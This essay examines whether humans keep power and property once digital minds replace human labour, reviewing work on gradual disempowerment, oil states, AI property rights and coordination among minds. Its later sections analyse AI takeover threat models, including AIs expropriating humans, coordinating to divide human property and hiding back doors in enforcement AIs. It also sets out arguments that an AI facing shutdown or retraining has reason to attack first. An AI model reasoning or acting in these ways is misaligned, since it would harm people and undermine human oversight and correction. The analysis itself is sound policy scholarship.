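Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario gradual because no AI has to seize power or even want it. In it, companies and governments replace people with cheaper and better machines, one job at a time, and those that refuse fall behind. They trace the effects through the economy, culture and the state.

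People influence the economy by working and shopping. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so firms mostly make what people want. Without wages, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to serve them.

Culture has had a different safeguard, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. This has limited the harm that ideologies can do, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could thrive while harming humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of AI carrying culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

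The state could in principle correct both problems, but that might make people more dependent on it. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People now rely on the government for food, and it no longer relies on them for taxes. If a later government wants to halve the payment, they can't strike, and they have little money to campaign against it, while the AI companies have plenty and would welcome a tax cut. If the government had also taken control of online media to protect people from manipulative AI, it could decide what they heard about the plan.

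Companies already use money from one field to gain influence in others. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. But humans can benefit from these links too, since voters who still control the state can tax companies and fund honest journalism, which helps them keep control. Kulveit and colleagues show how a loss of human influence in one field could spread to others, but whether it does depends on how much power people still have when their wages start to fall.

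### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse*. They say governments and companies look after people who bring them a return or could threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the return, so they expect governments and companies to stop investing in people. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

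The argument that humans will keep the jobs only they can do depends on someone paying for those jobs. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but if educated citizens no longer bring in taxes, the government has less reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine also suggest that if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

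### The evidence from oil states

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's dependence on oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later. After allowing for income, earlier level of democracy, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership, he found that oil exporters were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not.

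Ross found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people make fewer demands. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And an oil economy may never move most people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries differ in many ways that Ross could not measure, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

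Ross replied with Jørgen Juel Andersen in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect of oil to change at that point, and found that oil had since made transitions to democracy less likely. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, found instead that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival groups who would set up another dictatorship.

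These studies measure how countries are governed, not whether people are fed and safe. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), which calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

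Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought support with hospitals and schools. If they are right, oil money did not make Oman's rulers safe from their own people, which is partly reassuring for humans in a digital economy. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt a much weaker threat.

### Is digital labour like oil?

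A government funded by digital labour could need its people even less than an oil state does.

| What the government depends on | Oil state | State funded by digital labour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Oil, often through a state company | Taxes on firms that run digital minds |
| Soldiers and police | People | Possibly machines |
| Officials and judges | People | Possibly digital minds |
| Future income | Must prepare for the oil to run out | No need to prepare for a future without AI |
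| Can the source of revenue leave? | No | Partly |

Saudi Arabia's effort to diversify its economy gives it a reason to educate its people and let more women work. A state with digital labour would not have that reason.

The comparison with oil is weaker in the first and last rows. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hinder democracy only when governments received the money directly. Today's AI profits go to private companies, so a government has to tax those companies and may have to offer them something in return. Rulers who needed taxes from merchants once gave merchants a say in government. A government that lives on taxes from five AI companies may listen closely to them. A government that owned its digital workforce would be more like an oil state.

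A country's institutions before it gains new wealth may matter more than the source of that wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Several of the countries that lead in AI are also established democracies. But Norway gets most of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and its people still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. We don't know whether democracy can survive once citizens do none of these things, because no country has yet been in that position.

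### The race between jurisdictions

A government that wanted to protect people could still lose its tax base to one that didn't. Suppose a country has a digital economy of 1,000 and taxes it at 20 per cent, which gives it 200 to spend on humans, while a neighbour taxes at 10 per cent. Software can move next door in seconds. Data centres can't move, but their owners can install replacement chips next door as the old ones wear out. If chips last five years, a fifth of them wear out each year, so after three years the first country has 400 left to tax and collects 80. It would have collected 100 if it had matched its neighbour's rate.

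*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways such competition can lower standards. Countries with fewer scruples about the environment or the treatment of digital minds may grow faster and gain influence, even if no other country changes its policies. More careful countries may also relax their rules to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries limit AI to preserve human influence, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

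Companies want reliable courts, cheap power and protection from invasion as well as low taxes, so they don't always move to the country with the lowest rate. Rich countries have cut their corporate tax rates since the 1980s, yet they still collect at least as large a share of national income from corporate taxes as they did then. A government can also tax AI services where customers buy them, so that moving the data centre doesn't avoid the tax. This works well while humans are the main customers, but less well if digital minds mostly trade with each other in another country.

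The race is also weaker when protection is cheap. If food and medicine for humans cost 0.1 per cent of digital income, a company earning $1 billion a year would save at most $1 million a year by leaving, which might not cover the cost of the move. But a limit on waste heat could cost enough to make moving worthwhile. Countries could agree on common rules, but each would gain by secretly breaking them.

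### Which humans keep their leverage

Even if digital minds still depended on something humans supplied, most humans might gain nothing from it. Mohseni considers several identical groups of people, each of which can supply what the AI needs. If one group asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can ask for slightly less, win the contract and still be better off. The groups keep undercutting each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they supply.

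People need a chokepoint to keep their leverage, meaning something the AI can't get from anyone else. A company that makes the only suitable chips has one, and so does a government that controls the only large source of electricity. A million electricians could create one by forming a union, but only if the AI couldn't hire electricians outside it.

Mohseni also gives an example in which 5 per cent of people control the computing supply chain, and the other 95 per cent have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. The small group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. Everyone else depends on the AI's concern for humans at much lower levels of independence. At an independence of 0.5, the AI must put a weight of at least 0.81 on human welfare to keep them as well off as before AI, while a weight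 of 0.73 is enough for the average human.

With a weight between those two numbers, humans would be better off on average even though 95 per cent of them were worse off. Income statistics can hide losses in the same way. If five people in a hundred triple their income and the other 95 lose a tenth of theirs, average income rises by half a per cent.

The size of the gap in Mohseni's example comes from its assumptions. At an independence of 0.5, the majority would need no care from the AI if it had the same bargaining power as the small group and no more to lose in a conflict. The majority probably has less bargaining power because its members can replace one another, but nobody has measured how much less.

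For people outside the small group, a good outcome therefore depends on how its members treat them. Governments sometimes propose controlling advanced chips for safety. This would preserve human leverage over AI, but the officials and companies in charge of the chips would hold that leverage. Whether it protected anyone else would depend on whether those officials still had to answer to voters.

### Voters, pensioners and habit

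As long as only humans can vote, they can pass laws that tax digital minds and guarantee everyone an income, even if human workers are no longer useful. Humans would lose their majority if digital minds got the vote, since one mind could make a million copies of itself before an election.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians will rely on AI to advise on, write and interpret laws. Politicians already rely on civil servants for much of this, and a loyal AI might do it better. But voters might not be able to tell if it stopped being loyal. Everyone could have their own AI adviser to check. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help a little, but says that states and corporations pursue goals too. They could use the same technology with much larger budgets.

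Rich democracies already support many people who don't work. Some of this fits the incentive argument, since children will pay taxes later, and pensioners have already paid them and vote in large numbers. But these countries also care for people with severe lifelong disabilities, who may never hold a job and could never threaten a government. Law, moral conviction and the votes of their relatives explain this better than any economic return.

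That is good evidence that states can protect people they don't need. But people with such disabilities are a small part of the population, and working people pay for their care and can imagine needing it themselves. If nobody worked, owners of digital minds would have to pay for everyone else, and few of them would expect to need the same help. Habit might still keep a welfare system going for the first years, especially if growth made it cheap.

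### Would all humans lose power, or only most?

Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* share its worries about AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that governments may neglect citizens whose labour is worthless, but doubts that every human would lose power if AI did what its owners wanted. It argues that if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, copying them would push those wages down, and humans could tax the wages at more than 50%.

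The critique also points out that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the countries that host them. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people if they were about to lose control, and the group is small enough that its members could agree to stop. The critique estimates that a future in which everyone loses power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people hold nearly all power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

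Kulveit replied that a government's AI might serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say over what it collects or how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs learned to give way.

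Kulveit also argued that people who live on shares or benefits depend more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Someone replying on his behalf said that workers can earn more if they lose their savings, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. One of his co-authors added that leaders might see the danger and still choose short-term gains. For example, they could accept a deal that kept them rich for a century and then left everything to their AI. Once some leaders did this, others would have to follow to keep up.

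This dispute matters less for people who own little. Whether a few humans or none end up in power, everyone else has lost the means to make a government protect them. But humans in power may have friends, voters or a conscience, so whether everyone else is fed could still depend on which outcome occurs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the thesis for treating people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens each loss but little that would slow it. Yet people have often resisted new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced, many of them skilled professionals who know how to organise. Fear of future AI could start this conflict before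 the technology arrives.

Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason to expect later revolts to fail, since automated police could stop them. But until the police are automated, workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, so resistance has much better prospects early than late.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party keeps tight control over companies, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and under different rules. Some populations could keep their protection after others had lost theirs, although their governments would face competition from countries that spent less on people.

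## Would digital minds respect human property?

Digital minds would need property law for their own dealings even if they needed nothing from humans. A mind that rents chips, lends money to a copy of itself or buys a power station would want its contracts and ownership to be secure. If the same law covers a retired farmer's field, the minds have a reason to leave the field alone. Of all the replies to the fear that digital minds would neglect humans, this one requires the least goodwill from them, because it could work even if they were selfish.

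### One law for everyone

Hanson gave an early version of the argument in 1994, when he considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people don't do this, partly because they have tall friends, and partly because nobody knows where the killing would stop and blond people might be next. Young people could likewise refuse to pay for their parents' Social Security, but they keep paying.

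Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to banish uploads to space, tax them especially heavily or own them as property. In a footnote, he extended this advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

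Hanson returned to the subject in 2009 in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status, while experts at a workshop had wanted robots with the right values. Hanson argued instead that humans should care mainly that robots settle disputes with humans under the same law the robots use among themselves. Once robots are far more capable than humans, he wrote, humans will be in the position of people choosing a country to retire in. Such people look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and don't consult surveys of the inhabitants' values.

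### What robbing humans would cost

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi builds a full argument on the fear of being next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska (take its property without fair payment). Alaskans own about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every American outside Alaska. The other states could change the constitution to make the seizure legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Owners would wonder whether they were next, and people would work and invest less.

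His example of what follows expropriation is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took the peasants' grain and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war was also going on, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse.

A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to protect humans. Let h be the human share of all wealth, w the share that the robbers own, and p the amount by which the robbery raises their own risk of later losing everything. If they do nothing, they keep w. If they rob humans, they end up on average with (w + h)(1 − p). The robbery therefore doesn't pay if

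p > h/(w + h)

Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, and digital minds, acting together, own the other 99 per cent. Robbing humans is then a bad bet for the digital minds if it raises their risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

| Human share of wealth | Robbers' share | Added risk above which robbery doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1 percentage point |
| 1% | 10% | 9 percentage points |
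| 1% | 1% | 50 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01 percentage points |

A small gang would gain more relative to what it already owns, so deterring it would require a larger risk, though it would also have to get past all the other minds. The last row is more reassuring because as humans become relatively poorer, robbing them becomes less worthwhile, and even a slight fear of the consequences could protect them.

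Besides risking ruin, the robbers could make others invest less. If this lowered the value of everything the robbers owned by just over 1 per cent, they would lose by the robbery in the first row too.

### Where minds could draw the line

The added risk depends on whom the minds expect to be robbed next. Suppose each digital mind would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming a victim if robbery spread among them. If they think robbing humans has a 50 per cent chance of causing that spread, it adds ten percentage points to their risk, and they leave humans alone. But they might adopt a rule that only biological owners who do no work can lose their property. If they are 96 per cent sure that nobody will ever widen this rule, the added risk falls to 0.8 points (4 per cent of 20 per cent), and taking 1 per cent of all wealth is just worth the risk.

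In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised a similar objection, that digital minds could agree to protect everyone except those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that most AIs will one day be obsolete too, and will then have savings but no work, just like humans. He argued that a rule that lets others rob the idle would be bad for anyone who expects to stop working. He also wondered whether some AIs might want to retire.

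Perhaps the best AIs would never become obsolete. Filan imagined them doing 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs doing 40 per cent and humans doing none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs would still see the robbery of humans as a warning, and might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first. Humans would find it harder to make that threat, since much of what they own is land, which is hard to destroy.

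Assadi's reply works well against a rule about idleness. It works less well if the rule also requires the owner to be biological, because an obsolete AI would still not be biological. Assadi doubts that AIs would choose this dividing line. He expects many kinds of AI to work alongside humans in firms and countries, so conflicts would more often be between mixed groups than between AIs and humans. Emulations would blur the line further, since some would have living biological parents and any human who uploaded would cross it. But the line could still help reassure digital minds, because it is easy to check whether an owner is biological and they could be confident that the rule would not apply to them.

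How people treat animals gives some idea of how strong the fear of precedent is. Filan said that if it were strong, people would stop killing pigs to avoid setting a bad example for future AIs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this and that pigs don't respect anyone's rights either, while AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He added that the argument might be a reason for him to become vegetarian again. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about it.

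### Minds that act as one

Fear of setting a precedent would not stop an AI that controlled everything from robbing humans, because no one else could do the same to it. Assadi accepts this and says his proposal would not help much if one AI rapidly outgrew the rest of the economy. He put the chance of such a runaway improvement in software at 5 to 10 per cent. In the interview he gave a similar figure for the risk of something like human extinction or slavery if AIs get property rights, and guessed that the risk might be twice as high if they don't.

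Many AIs could also act like a single AI if they were good enough at making agreements. They could divide up human property and bind themselves never to rob each other. Assadi thinks this would be hard. Reading another AI's code wouldn't prove that it would keep a promise, because neural networks are opaque, even to the AIs that run on them. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. But a million copies of the same model might trust each other without any treaty.

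Assadi argues that being much better at coordination doesn't by itself lead to robbery. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with methods that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. Filan worried that AIs might make a leap as large as the invention of language, after which dealing with humans would seem as pointless as bargaining with ants. Assadi answered that humans, unlike ants, can understand an offer. He also expects each leap to leave some AIs behind, which would give those AIs the same reason to worry as before.

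Assadi's comparison leaves out another of the ice cream seller's protections, which is that he and Amazon are both subject to courts and police that neither of them runs. If Amazon ran the courts, his safety would depend on whether a rule that protected him was useful to Amazon.

### Legal rights for AIs

AIs can rely on property law only if it lets them own something. Today an AI system is itself property, and its owner may copy, retrain or delete it. The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this arrangement pushes humans and AIs towards war. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's is worth less to the owner than a more obedient replacement, so the owner wants to switch it off. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because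 it already expects to be shut down.

They model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to permanently disable the other, or leaves it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

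Peace gives the highest total, but each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A right not to be deleted could keep the peace between humans and AIs, but that peace would be fragile. In one version of the game, humans respect the right but still make the AIs work for them. The AIs get 1,500 if they obey, compared with 1,000 if they fight, and humans get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AIs.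 If humans became kinder and left them alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking. The AIs might also doubt that humans would honour the right for long.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already can. A court could then enforce an ordinary contract in which humans supply computing time and an AI supplies a cancer treatment. It couldn't enforce a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other because, as Salib explained to Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, no court would be left after a breach. But each ordinary deal benefits both sides, and an attack would permanently end their chance to make more.

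Suppose trade adds 200 a year to each side's payoff from peace, and each side values each year's gains 5 per cent less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 4,000, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 7,000, above the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but mutual attack is still possible because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. If trade adds only 50 a year, peace is worth 4,000 and a surprise attack is again the better choice.

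The game is about AIs of moderate power, which would risk something by fighting. It excludes AIs so powerful that they might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep humans worth trading with long after AI surpasses them, but Restrepo's model suggests that human work could keep some value and still be too unimportant to protect anyone.

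In Assadi's version of the argument, AIs would respect human property to keep their own secure, even if human labour were no longer worth buying and humans lived entirely on rents and dividends. He would give rights to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to another, and let them refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) also suggests bringing AIs into the legal system, with the right to own themselves and make contracts.

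If AIs kept their wages, companies might have little reason to build them. Assadi expects companies to train AIs that choose to hand over some of their pay, which would give developers a direct financial reason to get the AIs' goals right. Alternatively, the law could give developers a fixed share of the wages. Filan objected that if developers can make an AI give away its wages, they can presumably make it treat humans well too, so the property rights would be unnecessary. Assadi replied that later generations of AI may drift from the goals of the first, and that property law could still protect humans then.

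AIs that own nothing have little to lose from a revolt, but AIs with these rights could save and invest, become much richer than humans, and outbid them for land.

### Taking a little at a time

Few people think an ordinary tax puts all their property at risk. Digital minds could therefore take a great deal from humans through taxes without making each other fear for their own property. If human wealth would otherwise grow by almost 2 per cent a year, a tax of 4 per cent a year on the wealth of owners who do no work would halve that wealth in about three decades.

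Manipulation would worry other owners even less. An adviser much cleverer than its client could talk a family into selling its shares cheaply, and anyone who looked into the sale would find a valid contract. Courts can overturn contracts based on fraud, but they don't usually protect people from bad bargains. Other minds might conclude from the loss that the family had needed a better adviser, not that property was unsafe.

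Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation. When Filan asked about partial expropriation, Assadi agreed that it can be economically rational and said that some people would probably lose their property in future wars and revolutions. He thought humans would be much more likely to lose some of their property in a war if AIs had no rights. Partial loss is very different from extinction, as he says, but humans who lost nine-tenths of their property might not be able to live on the rest.

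### Who would enforce the law?

Mohseni argues that legal rights don't remove the need for AIs to care about humans. Rights to trade prevent conflict only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the law, and once the AI can do without humans, trade with them is worth nothing to it. A law that still bound the AI could protect humans, but somebody would have to enforce it. If another AI enforces it, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is instead a constraint built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment.

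Assadi's argument partly avoids this problem. Fear of setting a precedent could deter even an AI that doesn't need humans. Unlike a threat to cut power lines, this fear doesn't weaken as the economy grows, because a mind that becomes ten times as rich has ten times as much to lose if property stops being safe.

Digital minds would not have to be fond of humans to enforce their property rights. They will need courts and police for disputes among themselves, and applying one rule to every owner might be simpler than deciding which owners to protect. But this would protect humans only if the courts acted on their complaints. Punishing a thief takes effort and benefits every owner, so each mind would prefer that another do it. If the victims were humans whom no digital mind needed, the minds might let the case drop.

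A few violations could be enough to end AIs' respect for human property. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to take human property, and that after the first robbery the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one would decide to rob humans. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and hoped that AIs would police each other to protect the property system.

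### Pensioners, Alaska, the Cherokee and Tasmania

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares future humans to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20 per cent of it to support old people. Few would do so voluntarily, but paying is easier than living as an outlaw or moving abroad, though they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent. This is good evidence that large transfers don't depend on affection. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to be old one day, whereas digital minds won't expect to become biological humans. One of Patel's readers also objected that groups which lost their economic power, such as Europe's aristocrats, have rarely kept their political power.

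The Alaska thought experiment doesn't show which of Alaskans' many protections keeps their property safe. Alaskans produce goods, own guns and have relatives in other states, and Filan pointed out that he could easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's place. The idle humans in Assadi's argument would have none of these protections, and nobody knows whether fear of precedent alone would be enough to protect their property.

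Assadi is right that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Spain made Aztec royals into nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. According to an account he cites, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and use the land for grazing, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But in the Mexican and Chinese examples, the conquered people were useful to their conquerors. The nobles helped the Spanish govern, and the Mongols could tax the farmers only if they let them live.

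The Cherokee case is harder to reconcile with the view that integration protects a group's property. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and fought harder.

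That cost was real, but it didn't stop Jackson, and it didn't spread in the way Assadi's argument requires. The government took Native Americans' land while property among whites stayed secure enough for the economy to grow, and few white landowners seem to have feared that their farms would be next. Assadi attributes the removal largely to racism, which a purely calculating AI would not share. Yet many settlers simply wanted the land, and the government didn't have enough police to keep them out.

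In Tasmania, British settlers killed much of the Aboriginal population in the early 1800s and exiled most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where nearly all of them died. Descendants of Aboriginal women and seal hunters survived. Assadi regards this as the closest case to what people fear from AI. He attributes the outcome to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system, and the absence of Tasmanian authorities who could negotiate. Digital minds differ in an important way because they would start out under human law. But the gap between them and humans could later become just as wide, and none of these cases shows whether shared law would survive such a gap.

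### People and harms outside property law

Even perfectly secure property rights would not protect people who own nothing. Unless someone gave them assets, they would depend on relatives, charity or state benefits, and a government can usually cut a benefit without taking anyone's property. Children would be safe only if an adult with property supported them.

Laws against killing are a separate matter. Digital minds might want such laws for themselves, but a mind with backups loses much less when its computer is destroyed than a human loses by being killed. It might care more about a law against stealing copies of itself, but that law wouldn't protect a human from an attacker who wants nothing the human owns.

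Digital minds could also harm property owners without breaking any property rule, for example by no longer paying for disease control or by outbidding everyone for grain. A landowner can sometimes sue a neighbour whose factory poisons a well. It would be much harder to sue over the waste heat of ten million computers with different owners if each computer warmed the town too little to measure. A family might have to leave because of the heat even though it still legally owned its house.

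## Could digital minds agree to limit their own competition?

A town overheated by ten million computers can't sue their owners one by one, but a heat limit that bound all of them would save it. The owners might even vote for the limit, since each may care a little about the town and be willing to cut back if its rivals must do the same.

The hundred minds in the free-riding example are in this position. None gives anything, yet each would gain 4 if a law made every mind give one unit. Such a mind could vote for the law and then try to evade it without any change in its values.

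### Why a voluntary contract may fail

Digital minds could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough of them join. Forethought examined such contracts and doubts they would work. If every mind has to sign, a single refusal, even an irrational one, blocks the contract. If only nine in ten have to sign, each mind would prefer to be among the tenth that don't.

Suppose there are 10,000 minds, and each gains 0.0005 from every unit spent on humans, so a unit is still worth 5 to the group. The contract requires each signatory to spend one unit on humans once 9,000 minds have signed. A mind that signs gains 3.5 if its signature is needed to reach 9,000, but loses almost 1 if the contract would have taken effect without it. If each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of signing, its signature is needed in only about one in 38 of the cases where the contract takes effect. Each mind therefore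 does better by not signing.

Paying signatories a little if the deal fails doesn't help much, because a mind is tempted to stay out when it hopes the deal will succeed without it. Matching donations would need someone to fund the match. Forethought's researchers looked less closely at schemes with many rounds, where each donor can see who paid last time, so a voluntary solution may still exist. For now they favour governments that can tax.

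### Bostrom's taxes and subsidies

In 2004, Bostrom proposed taxes for a related purpose, to change which minds multiply fastest. He pointed out that laws already influence this. A state could ban uploads from outsourcing their thinking, to stop those who do so from crowding out the rest, but a ban would be expensive because outsourcing is the best way to do many jobs. A tax would leave outsourcing in use where it earned most, and the revenue could subsidise the minds that Bostrom wanted to keep. He saw no need to eliminate the others. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might even benefit everyone else by enlarging the economy.

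The same method could support minds that pay for humans. Suppose these minds, the carers, own 60 per cent of all wealth and give humans 10 per cent of the income they could otherwise reinvest. A 6 per cent tax on the investable income of neglectful minds, paid to the carers, would make both groups' wealth grow at the same rate. Humans would receive as much as before, but the neglectful minds would now share the cost.

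If one country did this alone, it would fall behind a rival that spent nothing on humans. At 6 per cent, its relative wealth would halve after about 17 doublings of the economy, or 17 months in Hanson's baseline. Bostrom added that countries might foresee this and drop the policy long before they were overtaken. He concluded that only a singleton could make the policy last. A singleton is a world order with a single top decision-making power that can enforce its rules everywhere, so it has no outside rival. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or a stable alliance of leading states. Bostrom also included a widely shared moral code, provided it ensured its own enforcement.

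His "only" is too strong when the cost of protection stays fixed as the economy grows, because selection against those who pay it soon fades. The argument holds when the cost grows with the economy, as it does for limits on heat or farmland use.

### What changes when the aim is to protect humans

Bostrom wanted to protect minds that enjoy life, whether biological or digital. A singleton that followed his plan exactly could subsidise billions of happy uploads while the last biological humans starved.

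A plan to protect humans would need a different tax. An upload doesn't harm humans by buying its arithmetic from a specialist, but its waste heat might harm them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Energy use would reach that level after about 12 doublings. Heat is also easier to tax than joylessness, because an inspector can measure a data centre's power supply but would struggle to find out whether the minds inside enjoy their work.

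Bostrom's subsidy would also work differently for humans than for cheerful uploads. The uploads could use the money to copy themselves and maintain their share of the population. Humans reproduce slowly and would need support for as long as they existed. They would also need others to vote for that support, whereas cheerful uploads would themselves receive the subsidy they voted for.

### Shulman's superorganisms

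Copies of one mind may agree more easily than strangers do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group. An emulation might consider being deleted and replaced by last night's copy no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might fear death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

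Such a group would have large advantages at work. It could save a worker's state at its sharpest, run a fresh copy for each short task and then delete it. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid ordinary emulations for the computers they need to stay alive.

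A superorganism could also limit competition among its own members. Ordinary emulations with a valuable new skill would copy themselves until the extra profit was gone. A superorganism could make fewer copies and keep the profit, without needing a patent.

Shulman thought governments could use this loyalty. A state could staff its police with copies of one trusted officer, perhaps one for every resident, and replace each with a fresh copy before its values had time to change. This would remove the tipping point in Mohseni's model of sanctions, because officers restored from a saved state would not become neglectful along with everyone else. But they would enforce whatever the person who chose the saved state wanted, which Shulman said could be a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

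### Inspectors that rivals could trust

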